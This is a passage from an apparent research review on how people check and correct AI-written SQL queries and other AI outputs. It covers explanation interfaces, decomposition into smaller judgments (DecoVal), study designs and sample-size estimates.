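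Dividing the work this way is older than language models. Bernstein, Little and colleagues published *Soylent* in 2010 and a shorter version in 2015. Soylent was a Microsoft Word add-in that sent passages to paid online workers for shortening or proofreading. One group of workers marked the places that needed attention, a second rewrote them and a third voted on the rewrites. Workers could not vote on a paragraph they had helped rewrite.

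Bernstein and colleagues didn't let one person find and fix an error in a single step, because workers who wanted to do as little as possible would choose whatever was easiest to fix. One worker, given a school essay full of mistakes, changed only a single letter in "comradeship", the one word that a web browser would have underlined. They base their argument on experience with more than 10,000 workers rather than on a controlled comparison, and a manager checking her own query has more reason to care than a stranger earning a few cents. But a query tool could create a similar temptation, since somebody given a drop-down menu of columns may check only for a wrong column.

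Bernstein and colleagues could see where their proofreading process failed because they scored finding and fixing separately. They ran it on five texts containing 49 errors. The workers caught 33 errors (67% recall) and fixed 29 of those (an 88% repair rate). A joint score would be 59%, the share of all errors fixed. The separate scores show that workers had not marked 16 of the 20 remaining errors, so perfect repairs would have fixed only four more.

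The recall figure is somewhat generous, since an error counted as caught if it lay anywhere in a marked passage. All four failed repairs were in passages that contained another error, and the workers had fixed only the most noticeable one. The voting stage seems to have helped. Of 62 suggested rewrites, 28 were ungrammatical, yet the voters' choices produced 29 correct repairs. This supports having a different person check each repair as a separate step.

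SQL may be harder to divide than prose. Kittur (2015), in a commentary printed with the 2015 version, noted that the method has trouble with changes that affect a large area or several related places at once. The lasting repair to the voucher query is such a change. Someone given only the line `LIMIT 1` and asked to fix it would probably write `LIMIT 2`.

Finally, experimenters studying validation have to show people correct outputs as well as wrong ones. If every query is wrong, as in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, a participant who distrusts everything looks like a perfect validator, and the study can't measure specificity, the share of correct outputs that people accept. Using only wrong queries is reasonable in a study of repair.

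### Is a caught error worth anything without a repair?

Gordon and colleagues give the strongest reasons to doubt that validation should be measured on its own. They argue that a user who finds a mistake needs help deciding whether to rewrite the request, work on the faulty output or give up on the AI for that task. Nilayam and colleagues add that pushing language models to detect more errors leads to extra revisions, most of which will be wrong.

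The value of catching an error depends on the harm it would have done. Suppose a right result scores 1, a result that the user withholds scores 0, and a silent error scores −c. If users recognise their failed repairs, 100 queries score 78 − 4c with interface A and 78 − 20c with interface B. The interfaces are equally good if silent errors do no harm (c = 0). If a silent error does as much harm as a right result does good (c = 1), A scores 74 and B scores 58. Gordon and colleagues similarly distinguish a wrong spreadsheet formula in an exploratory analysis, where it may hardly matter, from the same formula behind a critical business decision.

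The sales manager can hold back her vouchers for a day and ask a colleague, so catching an error is very useful to her even if she can't fix it herself. The objection is stronger where a deadline forces her to use some answer, where nobody is available to take over, or where people routinely think their failed repairs have worked. Even then, designers need to know whether users are missing errors or failing to fix them. Nilayam and colleagues could identify bad revisions as the main problem only because they measured whether people revised an answer separately from whether they got it right.

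### Finding faults by trying fixes

People may also find an error by changing something and seeing what happens. In the earlier example, the manager could delete "return the first record" from a STEPS explanation and see Ana and Ben tied at the top. Gordon and colleagues describe a spreadsheet tool that turns AI-written code into numbered steps in plain language. The user edits a step, watches the code change and gradually learns how the system interprets her words. If experimenters ask for a verdict before people can make such changes, people will miss errors they would have caught with the whole tool.

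Claude 3 Haiku's results show how large the gap might be, at least for a model. It recognised 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, corrected 29% when asked to verify its work and fix any errors, and corrected 61% when given up to three rounds of checking and solving again. Li suggests that it sometimes replaced a wrong solution without recognising the error. Its initial verdicts would have been a very poor guide to the final results. Solving a problem again can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, but Li tested only wrong answers.

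A single verdict given before editing may miss errors that people notice only when they try fixes. Experimenters can account for this by asking for a second verdict on the original query after the person has finished editing. If recall is 60% before editing and 75% after, then trying fixes helped people catch another 15% of the errors. A joint score for validation and correction would hide that benefit, so people who think editing helps reveal errors have as much reason as anyone to want both verdicts.

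The example does show that explanation and correction can overlap. Running a changed copy of a query can help the user understand the original, even though she has to edit the copy. A tool could let her experiment on a scratch copy without submitting the result, so that she could still use edits to validate the query while someone else repaired it.

### Testing the two together

A third objection is that explanation and correction may affect each other. Kulesza and colleagues expected people to pay more attention to an explanation when they could act on it. If they were right, an experiment with explanations alone would underestimate how much explanations help in a tool that also allows corrections. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) found that the effect of explanations on people's frustration and trust depended on whether they could also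 make corrections, but they didn't measure whether people caught errors.

This is a good reason to test the features together, but it isn't a reason to merge the scores. An experiment can vary both features and still record each outcome separately. The simplest version has four groups:

| | No correction interface | Correction interface |
|---|---|---|
| **No explanation** | Query and result; accept or reject | The same, then an editor |
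| **Explanation** | Query, result and explanation; accept or reject | The same, then an editor |

Participants know from the start which features they will have. Each participant sees a question, a description of the tables and a candidate query. About half of the queries are correct. Before any editing is allowed, participants accept or reject the query and, if they reject it, point to the fault. Those with a correction interface can then edit any query, including one they accepted. At the end, they judge the original query again and also judge their own version.

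The first verdict gives recall, specificity and localization in all four groups. The groups with an editor also give the repair rate, the share of failed repairs that people thought had worked, and end-to-end accuracy. Nobody has edited anything before the first verdict, so a difference in recall between people with and without an editor must come from expecting to use one. This comparison would directly test whether people read more carefully when they can act on what they read.

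Suppose that first-verdict recall is 50% with neither feature, 60% with an explanation, 50% with a correction interface and 75% with both. The explanation adds 10 points by itself and 25 points when people can also make corrections. The 15-point difference is the interaction between the two features. Experiments that tested one feature at a time would find a small benefit from explanations and none from the correction interface, and would miss the extra 15 points from combining them.

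Asking people for a verdict first may change how they behave. In an ordinary tool, they can glance at a query and carry on, but having to decide could make them read more carefully and so raise recall in every group. People who have accepted a query may also be reluctant to change it a minute later, which would lower end-to-end accuracy. To measure these effects, experimenters could let a random half of the people with a correction interface skip the early verdict. If both halves reach similar final accuracy, asking for the verdict has probably done little to distort the results. The groups without an editor can't have this control, because their verdict is the only thing they produce.

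### How many judgments it would take

The number of judgments needed depends mainly on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. For two recall rates, r₁ and r₂, a standard approximation for the number of wrong-query judgments on each side is

7.85 × [r₁ × (1 − r₁) + r₂ × (1 − r₂)] ÷ (r₁ − r₂)².

The constant 7.85 corresponds to the usual 5% risk of a false positive and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To compare recall of 50% with recall of 65%, a study needs 7.85 × 0.4775 ÷ 0.0225, or about 167 judgments of wrong queries in each group. Only judgments of wrong queries count towards recall, so if half of the queries are right, each group needs twice as many judgments in total.

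| Difference of 15 points in | Wrong-query judgments per group | Wrong-query judgments in total | All judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall with and without a correction interface, averaged over explanation | 84 | about 330 | about 670 |
| Recall between two particular groups | 167 | about 670 | about 1,340 |
| The gain from explanation with and without a correction interface (the interaction) | about 320 | about 1,300 | about 2,600 |

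These totals are only correct if every judgment is independent, but one person's judgments are correlated because a careful person tends to be careful every time. If each person judges m wrong queries and the correlation between her judgments is ρ, the totals grow by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. With eight wrong queries each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7. The comparison with and without a correction interface would then need about 70 people, each judging eight wrong and eight right queries, and the interaction would need about 275. Queries also differ in difficulty, so the study should use many of them rather than show everyone the same few.

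Seventy people is an ordinary size for a laboratory study, but with long queries each participant would need a lot of time. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' user study took a median of nearly nine minutes to judge a whole query, so judging 16 would take well over two hours. That study had only 11 judgments of wrong queries in each condition, enough to reliably detect a difference of around 50 points but not one of 15.

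Measuring validation takes considerably less effort when queries are shorter. The SQLucid study assigned 240 tasks to each tool, and about 125 of them began with a wrong query. Participants didn't reach all of those, but asking them one extra question before they began editing would have produced fairly close to the number of answers needed to compare recall between two tools.

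## Does an explanation alone help people tell right outputs from wrong ones?

If explanations help people catch errors, they should do so even when people can't change the output. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (Rai, Weiland and colleagues, 2024) tested this with AI-written SQL. Participants could call a result correct or incorrect but could not change the query behind it.

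### Three levels of explanation for SQL

The participants were 97 undergraduates without programming training. After ten practice queries, each judged 30 queries from Spider, of which 17 were right and 13 wrong. They saw the question, some sample rows from the database, the query's result and an explanation. Rai and colleagues assigned each person at random to one of three levels of explanation:

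- **Confidence score:** the average probability that the model gave to each piece of the query as it wrote it.
- **Score and highlights:** the same score, plus shading on the words of the question that most influenced the query. For a question about the airport with code "AKO", these were "name", "airport", "code" and "AKO".
- **Score, highlights and steps:** all of the above, plus an account of the query in plain English steps, with the data that each step produced.

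The steps are adapted from DIY and STEPS, so this comes close to testing how much those tools' explanations help people who can't edit anything.

| Explanation | People | Right queries accepted (specificity) | Wrong queries rejected (recall) | All judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 30 | 68.8% | 49.5% | 60.4% |
| Score and highlights | 32 | 68.6% | 48.6% | 59.9% |
| Score, highlights and steps | 35 | 72.8% | 45.3% | 60.9% |
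| Everyone | 97 | 70.2% | 47.7% | 60.4% |

Someone who accepted all 30 results without reading them would have scored 56.7%. The participants got about one more query right than that. They missed more than half of the wrong queries. About 36% of the results they accepted were wrong, compared with 43% of all the results they were given.

People who saw the steps were no better at telling right queries from wrong ones than people who saw only a score. Those who saw the steps accepted 73% of the right queries and 55% of the wrong ones, while those who saw only a score accepted 69% and 51%, a difference of 18 points in both groups. The steps may have made people slightly more willing to accept any query, but that shift could be chance. By the approximation used earlier for sample sizes, a comparison of groups this large can reliably detect a difference in recall of about 10 points, or about 14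 if each person's judgments have a correlation of 0.1, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the steps.

People spent an average of 36 seconds on each query when they saw the steps and 17 seconds when they saw only the score. Among people who saw highlights or steps, longer viewing was associated with higher accuracy. These explanations may help people who read them properly, but participants chose how long to look, so those who took longer may just have been more careful.

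The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can't show whether any of the three levels was better than the result alone. The group that saw only a score comes closest to having no explanation, because the scores carried little information. They were all above 95%, and participants complained of seeing 99.99% beside a wrong answer. But scores that high could encourage people to accept the result, so this group is a poor substitute for one shown no explanation.

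Participants also learned after each judgment whether they had been correct, which the sales manager does not. Feedback lets people find out how often the model fails and which signs to distrust, so without it people at work might catch even fewer errors. But feedback didn't help much here, since accuracy fell over the session except in the group with highlights. Rai and colleagues recommend highlights, the middle level, partly for this reason, but the recommendation rests on fitted trend lines, and that group's average accuracy was slightly the lowest of the three.

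Rai and colleagues took the queries from T5-base, a weak model even in 2024, because it would make plenty of errors. It got about 58% of Spider's questions right. Newer models make different mistakes on harder questions, so the 48% recall isn't a reliable predictor of how people do with current systems.

### Reasoning laid out step by step

Explanations have helped people more when they check arithmetic. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to check worked solutions to school word problems. Each person judged ten solutions and named the faulty step in any they rejected. Everyone got the same kind of reasoning, but in different formats. One group read plain text. The others had a summary of the problem, matching colors for each quantity and buttons to move through the reasoning,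 which appeared as text, as lines resembling code or as a graph with arrows between quantities. The buttons did not change the solution.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

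Nine of each person's ten solutions were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than any of the groups. Zhou and colleagues plot accuracy on the right solutions in a chart without stating the figures, but the totals put limits on recall:

correct verdicts = 0.9 × recall + 0.1 × specificity.

People using the graph caught at least 84.0% of the wrong solutions, with the minimum occurring if they accepted every right one. People reading plain text caught at most 81.7%, and they reached that figure only if they rejected every right solution. The graph's users therefore caught a larger share of errors regardless of how either group judged the right solutions. The possible ranges for the other two formats overlap with the range for plain text.

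Specificity is much less certain because each format had only about 31 judgments of correct solutions, too few to show whether the interactive formats made people more suspicious of everything. The localization results are more reassuring, since someone who rejects solutions indiscriminately still has to pick the faulty step out of four to seven. Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test statistic for verdicts, localization and time, which is probably a copying error. Their pairwise comparisons support the gains in verdicts and localization, but not in time.

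These conditions were favorable for checking because the planted errors were in mathematics that undergraduates could do themselves, and everything needed to find an error was on the screen. By contrast, nothing in the steps of the voucher query would remind the manager about ties.

Colored highlights had a very different effect in *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025). In this method, a language model marks the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them, with each pair shown in the same color. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading comprehension questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same answers without them.

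| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 84.5% | 54.8% | 47 s |
| Without highlights | 78.8% | 72.2% | 62 s |

Highlights made people about a quarter faster, but people who saw them accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for people who didn't. Participants varied a good deal. If the groups were about the same size, the six-point improvement on right answers could easily be chance, but the 17-point increase in wrong answers accepted is harder to dismiss.

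Nguyen and colleagues point out that language models are usually right and estimate that highlights would still raise people's overall accuracy in practice. By their figures, this holds if more than about 75% of the answers are right. If 90% are right, people who see highlights would judge 81.5% of answers correctly, compared with 78.2% for people who don't. But they would also accept more wrong answers, 45 in every 1,000 answers checked compared with 28.

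Neither team tested why color helped in one study and hurt in the other. The time limit in Nguyen and colleagues' study may have mattered, since Zhou and colleagues set none. Zhou and colleagues' interactive formats also summarized the problem and walked people through the solution step by step, while Nguyen and colleagues added only color. Because the model chose what to highlight, a fact it had overlooked might stay uncolored, which would draw readers' attention away from the evidence of the error.

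### Justifications and links in chatbot answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared chatbot answers with and without an explanation. They asked 308 adults eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot. Every participant saw two chatbot answers with nothing added, two with a paragraph of justification, two with links to three web pages, and two with both. One answer in each pair was wrong. Because each question had only two options, a participant's answer in effect showed whether they accepted or rejected the chatbot's.

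| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Justification | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Justification and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

A justification made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Links made them accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but most of the improvement in recall disappeared when they also saw a justification.

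Recall was low throughout, partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible than the right ones. Averaged over right and wrong answers, accuracy ranged from 44.5% with no aid to 52.6% with links, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Participants' comments help explain why justifications persuade. Twenty-eight people wrote that they went against the chatbot when it gave no explanation. "One sentence answers felt incomplete", one of them wrote. Readers who lack the knowledge to test a justification may judge it by how fluent and detailed it is, and language models write fluently whether or not they are right. One of Rai and colleagues' participants complained about the explained SQL: "The AI was often wrong but still convincing, which is concerning."

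A justification can also reveal an error. Three of the twelve justifications for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million, which is just under half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory justifications, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent justifications. The contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

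Links let people check an answer against something the chatbot didn't write, but 189 of the 308 participants opened none. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link rejected its answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who didn't. Those who clicked may have been more doubtful to begin with. The linked pages were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the sources chatbots cite. With tools that display the source text beside each extracted fact, people don't have to click, but they still have to read the text.

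### Understanding a query and judging it

Some studies of explanations measure whether people understand an output, but not whether they can tell if it is right. *MiXQL* (Schelhorn, Hohenloechter and Maedche, 2025) reports a 20-person pilot of a system that explains SQL in several forms at once. The explanations helped little with simple queries but substantially improved people's understanding of joins (which combine tables), aggregations and subqueries. The lasting repair to the voucher query contains an aggregation and a subquery, so such an explanation could help the manager read it. The pilot doesn't show whether it would also help her reject a wrong repair.

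Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured understanding and error correction in the same people and found that people can understand a model better without getting better at correcting its errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Everyone was shown the model's predicted prices, which were the same whether or not people could also see how it weighted each feature, such as floor area and number of bathrooms. People who saw how a two-feature model worked were best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better.

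The model greatly overpriced a few unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. People who could see how the model worked were worse at correcting these prices than people who saw only the prediction. Participants gave their own price instead of accepting or rejecting the model's, so the result doesn't translate directly into recall. It is still strong evidence that showing people how a model works can make them worse at spotting its mistakes.

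Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people missed the apartment's unusual layout because they were concentrating on the model's weights. In their last experiment, they showed some participants a line of text pointing out the layout, and the disadvantage of seeing the model's workings essentially disappeared. People also corrected the model better in an experiment where they made their own estimate before seeing the model's. For the voucher query, a similar warning would be a note that two customers are tied, and the equivalent of estimating first would be asking the manager how many names she expects before showing her the result.

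### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh effort against the benefit of being right when they choose whether to accept an AI output unchecked, check it or do the task themselves. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than redoing the task. If reading the explanation takes about as much work as starting from scratch, many people will do neither and accept the output.

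A simple version of this trade-off is that checking pays when

share of outputs that are wrong × recall × cost of a silent error > cost of checking.

Suppose the manager thinks 40% of queries are wrong, she catches 75% of errors when she checks, and she would lose ten minutes to each unnoticed error. She can then expect checking to save 0.40 × 0.75 × 10 = 3 minutes per query, so a check is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. If she thinks only 6% of queries are wrong, the limit falls to 27 seconds. As the AI improves, people have less reason to spend time checking each output, so a tool that makes checking quicker matters more.

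Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits could be reached, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. They named an exit rather than judging the AI's answer, but choosing the AI's wrong exit is much like accepting a wrong output. Some participants saw only the AI's choice, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

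In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could see the route. In the smallest, which they could solve at a glance, the route made no difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave the route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which take much more effort to follow. People did no better or worse with the directions than with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

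In two further experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. They were also willing to give up more pay for a drawn route when the maze was harder, and more for a drawn route than for written directions. This suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, which designers and employers can influence.

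Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation should let people verify the AI's answer, whether or not it describes how the AI reached it. For example, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check whether Einstein was born in Ulm. But if an AI says a film review is favorable, highlighting the phrases that led to that answer doesn't show whether it is right, because the critic may retract the praise in the last line.

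Fok sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanation never clearly helped the combination beat both. But the results were already known when Fok decided which explanations allowed verification, and it's easy to see an explanation as checkable once you know that it worked.

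This account explains why an accurate description of a query may not help anyone reject it. A route through a wall is obviously wrong, but "Return the first record" is a valid step, and a reader can see that it is a mistake only by comparing it with what the manager wanted. Fok notes that verification also requires the reader to know what a right answer would look like. DecoVal splits long queries into parts to try to make them easier to check.

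### What would count against this account

The account is hard to test because almost any result can be made to fit it afterwards. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that a drawn route would reduce over-reliance in medium-sized mazes. When it didn't, they suggested that the mazes weren't hard enough. Rai and colleagues' explained steps raise the same problem. Reading the steps is surely easier than writing SQL for people who have never programmed, so the steps should have improved recall. They didn't, but a defender can reply that the steps were too long to check easily. Had recall gone up, the same defender could have said it was because the steps were much easier than SQL.

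To avoid this, experimenters would have to measure how much effort checking takes before they look at recall. They could pay one group well for accuracy and time how long each person takes to do the task from scratch and to check an output reliably with each kind of explanation. A second group would then judge outputs under ordinary conditions. If the account is right, the second group's recall should improve most with the explanations that saved the first group the most time.

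Two results would count against the view that explanations help people catch errors by making outputs easier to check. In the first, an explanation cuts the time for a reliable check from five minutes to one, but people still miss just as many errors. In the second, an explanation saves no effort, but people catch more of the errors, so the gain must come from something else, such as paying more attention. If both happened regularly, designers would have little reason to focus on making outputs easier to check.

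Nguyen and colleagues' highlights could be such a counterexample. People decided faster with them and caught fewer errors, but they may have been faster because they checked less, rather than because careful checking had become easier. If a paid and motivated group could check reliably in less time with the highlights, the account would predict higher recall, and the 17-point fall would be evidence against it.

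Fok proposes a test and states his prediction in advance, which makes the result harder to explain away. People see a maze with three exits and must decide which has the shortest route from the start. The AI names an exit and draws the route to it. Fok predicts that this won't help, because checking the answer still requires finding the routes to the other two exits. He expects that drawing the shortest route to all three exits will help. If drawing one route helped as much as drawing all three, people would be getting something from the explanation other than a way to verify the answer.

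For SQL, the account predicts that explained steps will help most with long queries, as long as each step stays easy to check against the question. In Rai and colleagues' study, people who saw the steps did best on the medium and hard queries but, contrary to this prediction, much worse than the others on the extra-hard ones. The study had only three extra-hard queries, too few to settle the matter. An experiment with many long queries and a group that saw only the results would be a much better test.

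## Does splitting a query into smaller judgments help people catch errors?

Step-by-step explanations can make a query easier to read, but the reader still has to give a single verdict on all of it. Zhang and colleagues think this is a large part of the problem. A long query may combine several tables, filter them, group the rows and filter again, and the reader has to keep track of all this while comparing it with a sentence or two of English. DecoVal replaces the single verdict with several smaller ones. It doesn't let people change the query, so the experiments on it measure validation without correction.

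### How DecoVal cuts up a query

DecoVal divides a query into blocks, which are smaller SQL queries that read tables or the results of other blocks. Together, the blocks do exactly what the original query does, including any mistakes. DecoVal uses fixed rules to divide the query because a language model might change its meaning.

Each block comes with a description of its inputs and a sub-question that states what the block should return. The validator takes the inputs as given and decides whether the block's SQL answers the sub-question. If she rejects any block, DecoVal rejects the whole query.

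Zhang and colleagues explain this with a query from TPC-H, a standard set of business questions for testing databases. The question concerns parts of one brand in one type of container. It asks for the average yearly revenue from small orders, meaning order lines whose quantity is below 20% of the average quantity for the same part. The query becomes four blocks:

| Block | Sub-question |
|---|---|
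| 1 | Which parts have the right brand and container? |
| 2 | For a given part, what is 20% of its average quantity? |
| 3 | Which order lines are below the threshold for their part? |
| 4 | What is the average yearly revenue from those lines? |

Block 3 passes each part to block 2 and gets back its threshold. In simplified form, with `x` standing for the part, block 2 is:

```sql
SELECT 0.2 * AVG(quantity)
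FROM lineitem
WHERE partkey = x;
```

Suppose the AI leaves out the last line, which links the average to the part. If customers usually buy 100 of one part and 10 of another, and order both equally often, the thresholds should be 20 and 2. Without the link, both parts get a threshold of 11, so the query counts every ordinary order for the second part as small. In the full query, the faulty condition still looks like a sensible filter for small orders. The mistake is easier to see in block 2, because the sub-question is about a given part and the SQL doesn't refer to one.

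The English steps in STEPS describe what the SQL does, whereas DecoVal's sub-questions describe what each block should do. A language model writes each sub-question from the user's question, the table descriptions and the needs of later blocks, without seeing that block's SQL. The validator can then compare the block with a separate statement of its purpose.

DecoVal wouldn't help the sales manager with the voucher query. Its rules never separate grouping from the sorting and `LIMIT` that follow, so all five lines would stay in one block, and the sub-question would be her original question. The longer version that keeps ties could become three blocks: the count for each customer, the highest count, and the customers with that count.

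### Why a wrong query must contain a wrong block

Zhang and colleagues prove that if every block correctly answers its sub-question, the whole query correctly answers the user's question. A wrong query must therefore contain at least one wrong block, and a validator who judged every block correctly would never accept a wrong query. The proof requires that:

- the blocks recombine into a query that always returns the same result as the original;
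- the description of each input matches the sub-question of the block that produces it;
- any stated facts about the data, such as "each part appears only once", follow from the database's rules or from the sub-questions of earlier blocks;
- the final block's sub-question is the user's own question.

The software can ensure that the blocks recombine correctly, apart from unusual cases such as conditions that cause runtime errors. But language models write the sub-questions and the descriptions, and nothing guarantees that these match.

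The proof also works in only one direction, because a correct query can contain a block that fails its sub-question. Suppose the model's sub-question for block 1 is "parts of this brand and container that customers have bought", but the block lists all such parts, sold or not. Block 3 removes the unsold parts because they match no order lines, so the final answer is correct. A careful validator would still reject block 1 and therefore reject a correct query.

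### How small to make the blocks

Smaller blocks are easier to judge, but there are more of them, and each one has inputs that the validator must understand. DecoVal scores every possible way of splitting the query and picks the one with the highest score.

The score depends on thresholds for how much the validator can comfortably handle in one block. The defaults include two joins, three conditions and one grouping or other aggregation. If a block goes over a threshold, its excess is

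(amount in the block − threshold) ÷ threshold,

and the block's score is

2^(−total excess) × a factor for how meaningful its result is.

A language model rates that last factor and gives a block a lower score if its result makes no sense by itself or matches nothing in the question. DecoVal multiplies the scores of all the blocks and then reduces the product by about 0.1% for each judgment.

A query with four joins and six conditions, for example, exceeds both thresholds by 100%, so it scores 2^(−2), or 0.25. Splitting it into two meaningful blocks, each with two joins and three conditions, would raise the score to about 0.998. Splitting those blocks again would lower the score slightly, because neither exceeds a threshold.

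The penalty for an extra judgment is so small that the thresholds largely determine the size of the blocks. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds based on earlier research on SQL mistakes and their own sense of what is difficult, and haven't yet fitted them to people's actual verdicts. They describe the score as a measure of reliability, but it is better understood as a way to rank possible cuts. It can't be the literal probability of a correct verdict, because a whole query with the average excess in their tests would score about 0.01, and a coin toss would be right half the time.

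### Twenty students and four wrong queries

Zhang and colleagues invited 218 students who had taken a database course, and 20 took part. Each student judged one query as a whole and another split into DecoVal's blocks, without help from a language model. Half of them started with the whole query and the rest with the blocks.

The queries covered two questions about university departments, with two wrong queries for each. For the first question, the `LIMIT 1` query dropped tied subjects, and another query found the highest enrollment across all terms instead of in a single term. For the second, one query tested its categories in an order that made "high enrollment" impossible, and the other rounded down an average.

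Twenty students each judged two queries, for a total of 40 validations, but the results include only 34, 17 for each method. Zhang and colleagues dropped one correct query per question because too few students had judged it, which presumably explains the six missing validations.

| | Whole query | DecoVal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong queries rejected | 4 of 11 (36%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Right queries accepted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
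| Median time on wrong queries | 8.1 min | 15.5 min |
| Median time on right queries | 15.8 min | 11.8 min |

With DecoVal, students made nine of their ten rejections at the faulty block or at one that used its result. Students judging whole queries didn't have to point to a fault, so the study doesn't compare how well students located faults with each method. But students explained their verdicts in writing, and they named the actual mistake in 12 of the 14 rejections of wrong queries across both methods, so most of those who noticed a fault understood it.

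The difference in recall is large. If all 22 judgments of wrong queries are independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.02). That assumption is generous, because some students made two of those judgments and all 22 concern the same four queries. DecoVal may happen to suit those four queries, and having more students judge them wouldn't reveal that. Even if DecoVal had done better on all four, one method or the other would do so by chance one time in eight.

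The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, running from 59% to nearly 100% for DecoVal and from 11% to 69% for whole queries. Accepting six out of six correct queries is consistent with a true specificity as low as 54%, so the results don't rule out that DecoVal makes people reject many more correct queries.

Students spent nearly twice as long on wrong queries when they used DecoVal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that students reading a whole query stopped once they found the error, whereas DecoVal made them judge the remaining blocks. But only four of the 11 students who checked whole queries found an error, so their explanation doesn't account for why the other seven were quick. DecoVal may have helped partly by making people spend longer checking.

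It also gave students sub-questions and descriptions of each block's inputs, while the others had only the question, the tables and the SQL. The gain might therefore come from splitting the query, from the sub-questions or from both. A third group given the whole query and the same sub-questions would help separate these effects. The result is still very different from that of Rai and colleagues, who found that explained steps didn't improve recall. However, their participants had no programming training, while these students knew SQL.

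Smaller judgments don't necessarily take longer. *Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020) tested a tool that helps the International Energy Agency check statistical claims in its reports. The tool suggests the table, row, columns and formula for checking a claim, and the fact checker confirms them piece by piece. In 20 minutes, four experts using the tool averaged 23 claims each, while three using their usual spreadsheets and databases averaged seven. About a quarter of the claims contained planted errors. The experts using the tool made few mistakes, and in every case they had marked a true claim as false. The tool had been trained on the agency's past checks of the same report, so its suggestions were probably better than they would be for a new report.

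### The same test with AI validators

Language models can judge far more queries than 20 students can. Zhang and colleagues collected 305 AI-written queries, 62 right and 243 wrong, and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to accept or reject each one. They also had it judge each whole query once for each block DecoVal split it into, about four times on average, and counted the query as rejected if any verdict was a rejection. This comparison shows how much of DecoVal's gain comes just from asking more often.

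| Method | Wrong queries rejected (recall) | Right queries accepted (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole query, judged once | 25.1% | 88.7% |
| Whole query, judged repeatedly | 34.2% | 88.7% |
| Blocks cut at random | 39.1% | 83.9% |
| DecoVal's blocks | 39.9% | 85.5% |

DecoVal caught 97 errors, compared with 61 for a single verdict on the whole query. Repeated verdicts caught 83, so asking more often could account for 22 of the 36 extra errors. The remaining 14 are evidence that splitting the query also helps. Where the query was split mattered much less. DecoVal caught only two more errors than random splits did and accepted one more correct query.

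Splitting raised recall by 10 to 13 points in the simpler half of the query set and by 17 to 20 points in the more complex half. But most errors still went undetected, and about 73% of the queries that passed DecoVal's check were wrong.

The students had easier material than GPT-5.6 Sol, so their much higher recall doesn't show that people are better validators. Zhang and colleagues gave the students clarified questions that needed no special knowledge of the database, and self-explanatory column names. Many of the 305 queries came from BEAVER questions that do need such knowledge. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the database identifies a building only by the number 32. Splitting a query can isolate a condition on building 32, but the validator still has to know which building that is.

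### More judgments, more rejections

Rejecting a query whenever any block fails has a drawback. Suppose a validator wrongly rejects 5% of correct blocks, and a wrong query has one faulty block, which she catches half the time. If her judgments are independent and there are k blocks, then

specificity = 0.95^k

recall = 1 − 0.5 × 0.95^(k − 1).

| Blocks | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
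| 4 | 57% | 81% |
| 8 | 65% | 66% |

The validator is no better at spotting the fault with eight blocks than with one. Her recall rises only because she has more chances to reject a wrong query for a mistaken reason. Smaller blocks improve her judgment only if they make her better at catching the fault or less likely to reject a correct block. The students made nine rejections in the right place, which suggests that most of their detections were not luck.

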